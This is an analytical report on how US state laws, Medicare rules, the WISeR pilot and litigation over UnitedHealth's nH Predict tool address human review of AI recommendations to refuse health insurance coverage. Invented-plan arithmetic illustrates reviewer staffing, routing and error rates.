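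**The insurer must disclose its use of AI.** Utah's insurers will have to tell the regulator, every doctor in their network and every patient they insure if they use AI to review requests. The notice is general, so a patient who has been refused treatment won't learn from it what the software recommended in her case.

Insurers in Washington state must report the percentage of refusals that involved AI, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The percentage could show how widely AI is used, but it would indicate little about supervision. In the invented plan, every refusal begins with a recommendation from the software, so the plan would report 100% whether its reviewers corrected all 600 wrong recommendations or none of them.

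Alabama passed a law in April 2026 that also requires both review and disclosure. A licensed professional must evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's circumstances and the treating doctor's advice (Mondaq, 2026). Insurers must tell policyholders that they use AI and certify to the state that they periodically review it.

Neither Pennsylvania nor Oklahoma has yet joined these states. Pennsylvania's House of Representatives passed House Bill 1925 by 144 votes to 59 on 30 September 2026, and the bill then went to the state Senate (LegiScan, *PA HB1925*, 2026). Mondaq describes an early 2026 version of the bill, which would require a health professional who refuses care to document her assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI.

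Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have required a "qualified human professional" to review each decision, but it would not have required the reviewer to exercise independent judgment. LegiList's *HB 3675* (2026) shows no progress after the bill went to the House Rules Committee in February. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) still listed it as pending in July and reported that similar bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana had died.

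### One signature under several laws

The differences in wording matter most when a reviewer is in a hurry. Suppose one of the 600 wrong recommendations in the invented plan concerns a woman with arthritis who needs an expensive drug. The plan pays for it only if the patient has already tried a cheaper one. The software finds no record of the cheaper drug and recommends a refusal. But in a letter on page 12 of the file, her doctor explains that she took it for four months under a previous insurer and that it didn't help. The reviewer, a licensed rheumatologist, reads the software's summary, skips the letter and signs the refusal after 40 seconds.

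If a law requires only a qualified person's review, as Oklahoma's failed bill would have, the plan has a good defence, because a professional opened the case and made the decision. The plan could make the same argument in Georgia, because a clinical peer participated and the software did not overrule her. Iowa's specialty rule doesn't help the patient either, because the reviewer is a specialist in the right field.

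It could also argue that the software was not the "sole basis" for the refusal. That is the test in Iowa and in Nebraska's law, which *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes. The patient could reply that the reviewer contributed only a signature. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case on credit scores. An American court might do the same, but "sole basis" gives it little guidance on how much a human has to contribute.

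Arizona's law is much less favourable to the plan. If the reviewer were the plan's medical director, the director would have relied solely on the software's recommendation and exercised no independent judgment. In California and Washington, the reviewer would have breached a more concrete duty by not considering the treating doctor's recommendation.

That duty may be easier to enforce than a requirement of independent judgment, because such judgment is as hard to prove as a reviewer's awareness of automation bias under the AI Act. The plan's logs may show whether she opened page 12, although someone can open a page without reading it.

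Suppose instead that the reviewer read the letter carefully but wrongly concluded that four months was too short a trial. Her review would have met the requirements in all of these states, yet the patient would still have been refused a drug he or she was entitled to. The requirements govern how reviewers decide but set no minimum share of errors that they must catch, so an insurer can comply fully and still have a high rate of wrongful refusals.

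### The federal rules for Medicare Advantage

State laws of this kind generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of them. These plans follow rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

Two of its regulations are similar to California's law. The first, 42 CFR 422.101(c), requires a plan to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The second, 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a licence and expertise in a field appropriate to the treatment, but not necessarily the same specialty as the treating doctor. The rheumatologist in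 the invented plan would therefore have been qualified to review the case, but a decision that ignored the doctor's letter would have breached the duty to consider the patient's circumstances.

CMS said in February 2024 guidance that plans may use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but that an algorithm would not comply if it decided from a larger dataset instead of the individual patient's history and notes. For example, a prediction of how long a patient will need nursing care cannot by itself justify ending that care. Someone has to reassess the patient first. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Maryland adopted CMS's guardrails in a 2025 law.

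Medicare Advantage gives some reason to doubt how much such rules achieve. The requirement for professional review already applied in 2024, when, by KFF's count, 80.7% of appeals against refusals succeeded at least in part. Some succeeded only because the doctor supplied missing documents, and patients presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers were wrong. Still, many refusals were overturned at least in part despite the review requirement.

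(CMS is also testing AI-supported prior authorization in traditional Medicare, in a pilot called WISeR.)

### Federal limits on state laws

State legislation has another large gap. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the paperwork. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, prevents states from regulating these self-insured plans as insurance. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) notes this exclusion for one of the new state laws. The same insurer could use the same software to process requests from two colleagues in the same city, while state law protects only one of them.

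The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI in general. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states the administration considered too restrictive. Neither event invalidated the laws described here, since only Congress or a successful lawsuit could displace a state statute.

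The order may still have discouraged some legislators. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Oklahoma passed almost no rules on AI this year. One exception requires teachers to review anything AI produces before they use it in class, but the state has no such rule for refusals of medical treatment. Elsewhere the order had less effect. Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Utah, all led by Republicans, passed their laws after Trump had signed it, and both chambers in Washington State passed theirs with no votes against.

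State insurance laws on AI may also be harder for federal law to override than other state AI laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not normally override a state's insurance regulation unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still pass such a statute. If it did, Arizona's law would probably be the safest, because it regulates what a medical director does and would apply equally if he relied only on a colleague's memo. An earlier draft of the Arizona law banned the use of AI to refuse care on medical grounds, which would have been much easier to override.

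### Insurers' answer and the record of enforcement

Insurers maintain that their software never issues a refusal. If so, a ban on refusals by software changes little for them. Indiana requires disclosure when an insurer uses AI "to make an adverse determination" on a prior authorization request. An insurer that believes only its doctors make such determinations could conclude that it has nothing to disclose, even if software recommended every one of them. Washington's reporting rule is harder to avoid because it covers refusals in which AI was merely involved.

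Regulators have substantial powers against insurers that break these laws. California's regulators can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Iowa's insurance commissioner can suspend the authority of a review organisation that has a pattern of violations.

So far, regulators don't appear to have announced any penalty under the AI provisions. That is unsurprising for most states, whose laws took effect this summer or have yet to do so, but California's has been in force since January 2025. The closest example may be in Maryland, where the insurance regulator took action that the state medical society welcomed, according to the American Medical Association's update *March 27, 2026* (2026), but that action seems to have concerned downcoding rather than AI.

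The lack of penalties could mean that insurers comply, or that regulators can't easily tell when they don't. A regulator reading written policies won't learn that a reviewer signed a refusal after 40 seconds. Utah's insurers will have to report the average and median time between a request and a decision, but this includes the time a file spends in a queue, so a reviewer may have spent less than a minute on a request that took three days to decide.

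## Deciding whether human review can be the safeguard, and which cases it covers

The laws described so far require a person to be involved in the software's decisions about patients, mostly on the assumption that this person will catch the software's mistakes. An organisation planning its supervision first has to decide whether it can rely on a reviewer to do so. It then has to choose which cases to send for review, because a reviewer can only correct the decisions she sees.

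### The argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments should stop treating human review as the remedy for harmful algorithms. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policy documents, including laws, draft laws and official guidance. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism applies to reviewers, not monitors.

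His first objection is that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The policies rarely cite evidence to the contrary, and those that do mention research usually warn that people rely too much on algorithmic advice.

Green's second objection is that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. If a policy allows an algorithm on condition that a person reviews its output, and the review doesn't work, the policy allows a flawed algorithm. The agency can then point to the reviewer instead of defending the algorithm. When a decision turns out badly, both the agency and the software vendor can blame the reviewer.

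This objection has some force even if reviewers are fairly good. Suppose the reviewers in the invented health plan corrected half of the 600 wrong recommendations. If a regulator had accepted the software only because of the reviewers, their presence would have made the other 300 wrongful refusals possible. Patients would not necessarily do better without the software, because people who decide unaided also make mistakes. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

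He therefore proposes neither a ban on algorithms nor an end to human review. Instead, he would make the agency prove its case in two stages:

1. Before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency must justify the choice in writing. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must show evidence that their supervision works and that the algorithm improves their decisions.
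2. The agency must publish this justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the justification has passed a democratic public review.

Good evidence for the first stage may be hard to find. A reviewer's performance depends on her workload, her training and the interface she uses, so a study from another agency might not apply. An agency could learn more by having its own staff review old cases with known answers before the software affects anyone. The second stage is designed for governments and fits private insurers less well, though an insurance regulator could examine the same evidence.

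### What a person offers besides catching errors

Some reasons for keeping a person involved hold even if that person misses many of the AI's errors. Green discusses several of these reasons to explain why policymakers turned to human oversight.

Human review can allow for discretion. Social workers, benefits officials and others who apply a general policy to individuals meet cases the policy was not written for. For example, a plan might require patients to try a cheaper drug first, without making an exception for someone who is allergic to one of its ingredients. Software that recommends a refusal has applied the criteria correctly, so the recommendation would not count as an error in the plan's statistics. A human reviewer can see that the rule makes no sense for this patient, but she can only help if she has the power to depart from the criteria. That power also makes room again for prejudice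 and arbitrary decisions, which many governments wanted algorithms to prevent.

Another reason is dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and reports the scholar Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. A person who considers a case carefully treats the patient as an individual even if the decision is wrong, but the reviewer in the previous section who signed a refusal after 40 seconds did not.

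Patients also need someone to appeal to, who can hear what the file leaves out, explain the decision and change it. This person can act after the refusal, so this need is a reason to have a good appeals process even where checking every refusal beforehand achieves little. However, few patients appeal, and the process protects only those who do.

None of this addresses Green's claim about errors. Discretion, dignity and the chance to appeal are good reasons to have a person available, but they don't justify using software that would be unacceptable without one.

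### Where clinicians are scarce

In a health system with few clinicians, a rule that a person must review every decision could keep people from getting care. Suppose the invented plan could find only enough clinicians to review 1,000 requests a month properly, and the law required a review before any decision took effect. At the end of the first month, 9,000 of the 10,000 people would still be waiting, and the backlog would grow every month. About 6,840 of those 9,000 would meet the criteria, more than eleven times the 600 people the software would wrongly refuse if nobody checked its decisions.

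This is a strong argument against reviewing everything, but a weaker one against supervision. If the software could approve requests without a reviewer, the invented plan would have only 3,000 files to review. Its clinicians could review 1,000 of them, leaving 2,000 people waiting, of whom about 400 would qualify. The plan could also pay for every treatment that nobody had time to review. That would cost money, but no patient would lose care for lack of a reviewer.

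A clinic can't do the same when it is short of doctors rather than money. If a triage tool advises a patient that she doesn't need to see a doctor, and nobody is free to check the advice, the clinic can't give her an appointment instead. Every hour a doctor spends checking the tool is an hour not spent treating patients. The realistic alternative to lightly supervised software may then be no assessment at all, so Green's test could lead an agency to reject software that would have left patients better off.

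A shortage of clinicians can also become an excuse for giving poorer patients a worse system. With fewer clinicians, fewer people would notice that the software was failing. An organisation that uses a shortage as its justification should therefore have evidence that the software is accurate for its own patients, and at least one person who keeps checking that it is.

### Which cases a person sees

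An organisation that uses reviewers can show them every case, only the refusals, only the cases in which the software is uncertain, or a random sample. The table compares these choices for the invented plan. The third row is calculated by assuming that 1,000 of the recommended refusals score close to the approval threshold and that these include 350 of the 600 errors.

| Cases a person reviews (invented plan) | Files a month | Wrongful refusals she could correct | Errors out of her reach |
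|---|---:|---:|---|
| Every request | 10,000 | 600 | People who never made a request |
| Every recommended refusal | 3,000 | 600 | The above, plus wrongful approvals |
| Uncertain refusals only | 1,000 | 350 | The above, plus confident mistakes |
| A random tenth of refusals | 300 | About 60 | Wrongful approvals and most wrongful refusals |

**Reviewing every request** is the only option that lets a reviewer correct both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals before they take effect. A wrongful approval wastes money and can expose a patient to a useless operation. But reviewing every request means reading more than three times as many files as reviewing only refusals, and only one recommendation in 17 is wrong, compared with one in five among refusals. The reviewer might also turn some correct approvals into refusals.

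**Only refusals.** Most of the American state laws in the previous section take this approach, which makes sense if the main aim is to protect patients from losing care. It works less well in a care programme that selects patients by risk score. There, a low score amounts to a refusal, so a nurse who checks only the selected patients is in effect reviewing the approvals.

**Reviewing only uncertain cases** takes the least work per error found, provided that the software's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, which it may often not be. Software that fails to read a doctor's letter may still assign high certainty to the conclusion that the patient doesn't qualify. A biased model may likewise give members of group B very low scores rather than borderline ones, so the people it treats worst are the least likely to get a human review.

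Reviewing a random sample of 300 of the 3,000 recommended refusals would help only about 60 of the people whom the software had wrongly marked for refusal. But if the reviewers judged those files correctly, the plan could estimate that between roughly 16% and 24% of all its recommended refusals were wrong. It could also compare error rates between groups, which reviewers cannot do from a single file. On average, the sample would contain errors in 27 of 90 files from group B and 33 of 210 from group A. The plan could also look for mistakes among automatic approvals with little effort by reviewing a sample of them.

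An insurer can combine these choices, for example by reviewing all refusals and a sample of approvals. This would protect individual patients and give a monitor some idea of the approvals that reviewers don't see. No combination covers patients whose doctors have stopped requesting a treatment because they expect a refusal or a long wait.

### How routing shapes the outcome

Stacie Sutter points out that insurers' software determines which patients risk refusal. The same is true wherever people review only refusals. The risk of a wrongful refusal is the chance that the software sends a qualifying person to review, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer fails to correct the mistake.

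In the invented plan, the software sends 5.3% of qualifying people in group A and 19.7% of those in group B down this path. Suppose the reviewers correct half of the errors in each group. The wrongful-refusal rates fall to 2.6% and 9.9%, so a qualifying member of group B is still 3.7 times as likely as one of group A to go without care. Equally careful review reduces the number of people harmed but doesn't change the ratio between the groups. To remove the disparity, the reviewers would have to catch every error or a larger share of those affecting group B.

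Companies that sell such software describe it differently. Cohere Health, which reviews Medicare requests in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the Texas programme. The claim has some merit, because if an insurer would otherwise send every request to a reviewer, automatic approvals spare many patients the wait and the risk of a human mistake.

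But they don't help the patients left in the queue, who may be worse off if reviewers come to regard every file there as suspect. An insurer could test for this by mixing some requests that the software would have approved into the queue, without marking them. If reviewers refused many of these, that would show that the outcome depends on the routing as well as on the patient's condition.

### WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states

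Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the federal government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare, began to change that with a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington State. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), will run until the end of 2031. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and certain knee operations.

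In each state, a technology company, usually called a vendor, reviews the requests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). A doctor can send a request to the vendor directly or through the contractor that already processes Medicare claims. She can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

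CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation". The doctor may resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If Medicare later refuses to pay a claim, she or the patient can appeal.

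WISeR thus relies on human review of refusals only, and the vendors that arrange the review profit from refusing because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts that share at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The payment could affect which requests go to a clinician as well as what the clinician decides. A vendor earns nothing from an automatic approval, so it has a reason to set a high threshold for approval and send more requests to the review that can refuse them.

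CMS replies that the pilot gives vendors incentives to avoid wrongful refusals. It audits the vendors' decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate ones and can expel a vendor that makes too many. Vendors bear the cost of every resubmission and earn nothing from a refusal that a claims appeal overturns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and has published many of them. EFF calculates from these that low quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. If a vendor stood to earn $2,500 for refusing a $10,000 treatment, a 10% cut would still leave it $2,250. The appeal rule costs a vendor more, but only when a patient or doctor appeals and wins.

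### Approvals, delays and lost treatments

The best-known approval figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests received initial approval and the rate rose to 84% after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the 62% to federal and company officials, who had no obvious reason to understate it.

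If both percentages refer to all requests, well over half of those that failed at first succeeded later. Physicians may have corrected many bad recommendations, or doctors may have supplied records missing from the first request. The remaining 16% is not far above the 12% of standard requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2025, and WISeR targets doubtful treatments. The figures cover only one state during a short and troubled start.

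The start may have been worse in other states. EFF found in CMS's status reports that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington State, refused more than it approved. EFF is in a legal dispute with CMS and opposes weakly regulated government use of AI, but the numbers are CMS's own. They don't show how many refusals were wrong.

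Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours. CMS told members of Congress that decisions took one to about three days. In a letter, Rep. Suzan DelBene and other critics of the pilot object that this figure seems to cover only the vendor's own decision time (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). Doctors must then wait for a tracking number before they can submit a claim.

Hospitals report much longer waits. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, reports that the University of Washington's medical system waits an average of 15–20 days for answers. It also cites a survey by the state's hospital association, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight. Cantwell opposes WISeR, and hospitals lose income when it delays or prevents treatment. Still, Healthcare Dive reports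 that CMS itself ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, and EFF found a request in CMS's records that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

One of the patients Virtix refused was Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. Cantwell's office says he asked for a steroid injection in February, was refused on 4 March and was approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after applying. His wife said there had to be "a human touch in any authorization". Under CMS's rules, a clinician should already have reviewed the refusal. If one did, the review did not prevent the delay or give the couple any sense that a person had considered his case.

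The pilot has also reduced the number of treatments. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, funded by Arnold Ventures. They compared the change in the six pilot states with the change elsewhere, using 2024 and 2025 as the baseline for the first half of 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to that baseline, and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

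Part of the fall could be treatments that doctors never requested or patients gave up on. No reviewer would have seen those cases, so they would not appear in the approval rate or in a record of overrides.

### The government's defence and the pilot's future

The Trump administration argues that Medicare needs this scrutiny. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), as much as $1.8 billion of the $3 billion that Medicare spent on the targeted services may have gone on fraud, waste or abuse. The statement also lists human clinical review among the pilot's important safeguards. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, told CBS News that the aim was to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, 2026).

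Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that Medicare's average spending per service on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. This increase is a good reason to check claims for skin substitutes, but it doesn't show whether a vendor's clinician will notice when the software is wrong.

CMS began the pilot without the kind of proof that Green would require. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and wasn't fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which at least put the burden of the delay on Medicare rather than on patients. EFF has asked CMS for any accuracy or bias tests of the vendors' software, and says important questions about these systems remain open. According to DelBene and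 her colleagues, CMS still had not released comprehensive data on the pilot as of June 2026.

Congress didn't get to review WISeR before it started either. Federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, but the health department regarded its announcement of the pilot as guidance rather than a rule. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement was a rule because it placed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims. GAO did not assess how well the software or the clinicians worked.

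The decision allowed opponents to seek repeal through a fast-track procedure. The administration threatened a veto, and on 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the proposal (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes the vote as party-line. This suggests a risk for Green's second stage, since elected politicians may approve or reject a system for reasons that have little to do with evidence about its reviewers.

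The House Appropriations Committee also voted in June to bar CMS from spending federal funds on WISeR, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but the pilot was still running in the autumn. On 27 October EFF published more than 800 further pages of records. Cohen and Guariglia present them as evidence of additional failings in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). According to TechTarget, within the pilot's first three months CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for explanations or corrective plans.

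CMS still intends to expand the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services CMS might add. For some of these, even a 72-hour wait could be dangerous.

CMS also plans to exempt doctors who have had at least 90% of their requests approved, according to McDermott+'s *Three key takeaways from the CMS Innovation Center's new WISeR Model*. This would save reliable doctors a good deal of paperwork and give reviewers more time for other cases. But if a vendor's software wrongly refused one group of patients more often than others, doctors who treated many of them would find it harder to reach 90%, and their patients' requests would continue to go through the software.

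## Giving reviewers the time, evidence and authority to disagree

Once an organisation has chosen which cases a person reviews, her working conditions determine whether her review can change the decision. She can correct a wrong recommendation only if she has time to read the file, can see the whole record and knows the field well enough to judge it. She also needs the authority to override the software without being penalised, and an employer who doesn't reward her for agreeing with it. Two American lawsuits, one over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool and one over Cigna's PxDx system, allege in different ways that doctors played only a nominal part in refusals.

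### How many reviewers the work takes

The invented health plan sends 3,000 recommended refusals a month to its reviewers. Suppose it employs four reviewers, and each has 120 hours a month to review files after meetings, training and phone calls. Together they have 480 hours, or 9.6 minutes for each file.

If reading a record properly takes 20 minutes, reading 3,000 records takes 1,000 hours. With 120 hours available per reviewer, the plan needs nine reviewers, more than twice as many as it has.

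| Time spent on each file (invented plan) | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 seconds | 33 | 1 |
| 9.6 minutes | 480 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 9 |
| 20 minutes, plus 10 more for each of 600 overrides | 1,100 | 10 |

The last row matters because disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. A reviewer who overrides the software has to write down why and may have to phone the treating doctor first. If each override takes ten extra minutes, nine reviewers run out of time after 480 overrides, leaving 120 of the 600 wrong recommendations uncorrected. A manager who calculates staffing from reading time alone will therefore have too few reviewers to correct every error, probably without noticing.

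With only four reviewers, the invented plan could have them read 1,440 files properly and leave 1,560 unread. If the errors were spread evenly, about 312 would be in the unread files. The plan could instead have them skim every file, at 9.6 minutes each. That would look more thorough because a person would have opened every case, but nobody would know which half of each record went unread.

The 20-minute figure is an assumption, and a real insurer would have to measure its own, for example by timing reviewers on a sample of old files with no deadline. Review times would still vary widely around the average, since a repeat prescription may take five minutes and a transplant two hours. A fixed allowance per file would therefore leave reviewers most short of time on complicated cases.

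### The full record and the power to depart from the software

Extra time won't help a reviewer who can't see the evidence. In the invented plan, a letter on page 12 of the file showed that a woman with arthritis had already tried the cheaper drug. If the screen displayed only the software's summary, a reviewer could spend an hour on the case and still refuse the request. Reviewers need the complete record, the coverage criteria, and a way to ask the doctor for a missing document before they decide, so that they don't refuse requests by default when the file is incomplete.

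The reviewer also has to understand what she reads. A cancer doctor may not know whether four months is a fair trial of an arthritis drug, and state laws differ on whether the reviewer must share the treating doctor's specialty. Similarly, a reviewer in a benefits office needs to know the benefit rules and their exceptions.

Her authority also depends on whether overrides count against her when the organisation decides on pay or promotion. Small differences in effort can undermine it too. If she can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, she has a reason to agree when she is tired. The organisation could ask for a short written reason in both cases. At two minutes each, reasons for the 2,400 correct refusals in the invented plan would add 80 hours of work a month, much less than the time needed to read the files.

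Performance targets can undo all of this. A team that made no mistakes would agree with the invented plan's software in 80% of cases. If managers demanded 95% agreement, the team could override at most 150 of the 3,000 recommendations, and at least 450 of the 600 wrong ones would stand, however good the reviewers were. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a poor remedy, because reviewers could meet it by approving requests at random.

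### nH Predict and the reported 1% target

Reporting on nH Predict centres on a target of this kind. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, described how it works in a 2023 article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million. It then uses their histories to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home, and gives a target discharge date. NaviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performs in practice.

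An estimate based on similar patients can help a family prepare for someone's return home, but a reviewer can't learn from it whether this particular patient can get to the bathroom alone. In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. According to records obtained by STAT, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days two days before the refusal, when asserting that she no longer qualified. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The case predates UnitedHealth's ownership of naviHealth, so it is weak evidence about UnitedHealth's reviewers, but it does show a doctor using the prediction as a reason for ending payment.

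STAT later reported that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who strayed from the predictions risked being fired. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* summarises these findings. Health Care Uncovered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* quotes STAT as saying that internal documents showed this target for 2023.

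An overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted total leaves very little room, even though long stays can offset short ones. Suppose 100 patients have predicted stays of 17 days each, or 1,700 days in total. The margin for the whole group is 17 days, and one patient who needed three more weeks would exceed it unless others left early. Because the target measures closeness to the prediction, an employee who correctly recognised a slow recovery would also make her figures worse.

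### The company's account

UnitedHealth has consistently replied that doctors make the coverage decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make them, under Medicare's criteria (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who work directly with patients and nursing homes. Coordinators may approve further days but may not refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are all physicians and receive eight to twelve weeks of initial training. The director reviews the patient's clinical information individually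 and, the company says, doesn't rely on nH Predict.

This division of authority is sensible in principle because the staff who know the patient best can act alone in her favour. A target for length of stay would work against it by giving coordinators a reason not to use that power.

The memorandum also concedes that nH Predict has some influence. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still needs a nursing home, although they have the final say over the schedule. In *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, patients and their advocates told KFF Health News of a "suspicious coincidence" in which coverage often ended on the predicted discharge date. The scheduling might partly explain this, because if checks take place around that date, refusals will cluster there even if the medical directors judge each case independently. Better evidence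 of their independence would be how often patients who had not recovered by the predicted date kept their coverage.

An October 2024 staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a UnitedHealthcare committee had approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it led to faster reviews and more refusals. The subcommittee also found that refusals of requests for nursing home care rose much faster once naviHealth took over managing them. The refusal rate reached 12.6% in 2022, according to a July 2026 letter from the subcommittee. The timing alone can't show that naviHealth's nH Predict tool caused the increase, because the company also brought its own staff and procedures, and UnitedHealth says its directors never relied on the tool to refuse a prior authorization request.

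### What the court has decided so far

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate. They cite the share of refusals reversed on appeal, which is the source of the often-repeated "90% error rate".

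Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs, entered a nursing home in December 2023 with a prescription for a month of therapy. *Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) summarises her complaint that UnitedHealth ended coverage after ten days, when she could say only a few words and could not walk unaided.

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he made no finding about how UnitedHealth reached its decisions.

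Tunheim first had to decide whether the patients could sue, because none had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal. He waived that requirement. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued new refusals after patients won appeals, and paid the few claims that reached the late stages. If so, almost no case could have reached a court. Tunheim also accepted that patients who went without care could suffer harm that later payment would not repair.

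Most of the claims then failed because the federal rules for Medicare Advantage override state law on the same matters. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for example, the court would have had to judge how a plan makes coverage decisions, which those rules govern.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because they depend on UnitedHealth's promise to members, in its plan documents, that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court can compare that promise with what happened without ruling on whether any refusal was medically justified. An insurer that had made no promise about who decides would not have faced these claims.

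The promise also leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as making a decision. If a physician signed every refusal, UnitedHealth can say that physicians made the decisions. The patients would have to persuade the court that deciding requires more than signing, or that the directors were not free to decide otherwise.

Evidence on that point may come from the documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required the company to produce:

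- policies and training materials for nursing home claims since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth's plans began using nH Predict
- documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay
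- documents on the oversight of nH Predict by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and the names of the board's members.

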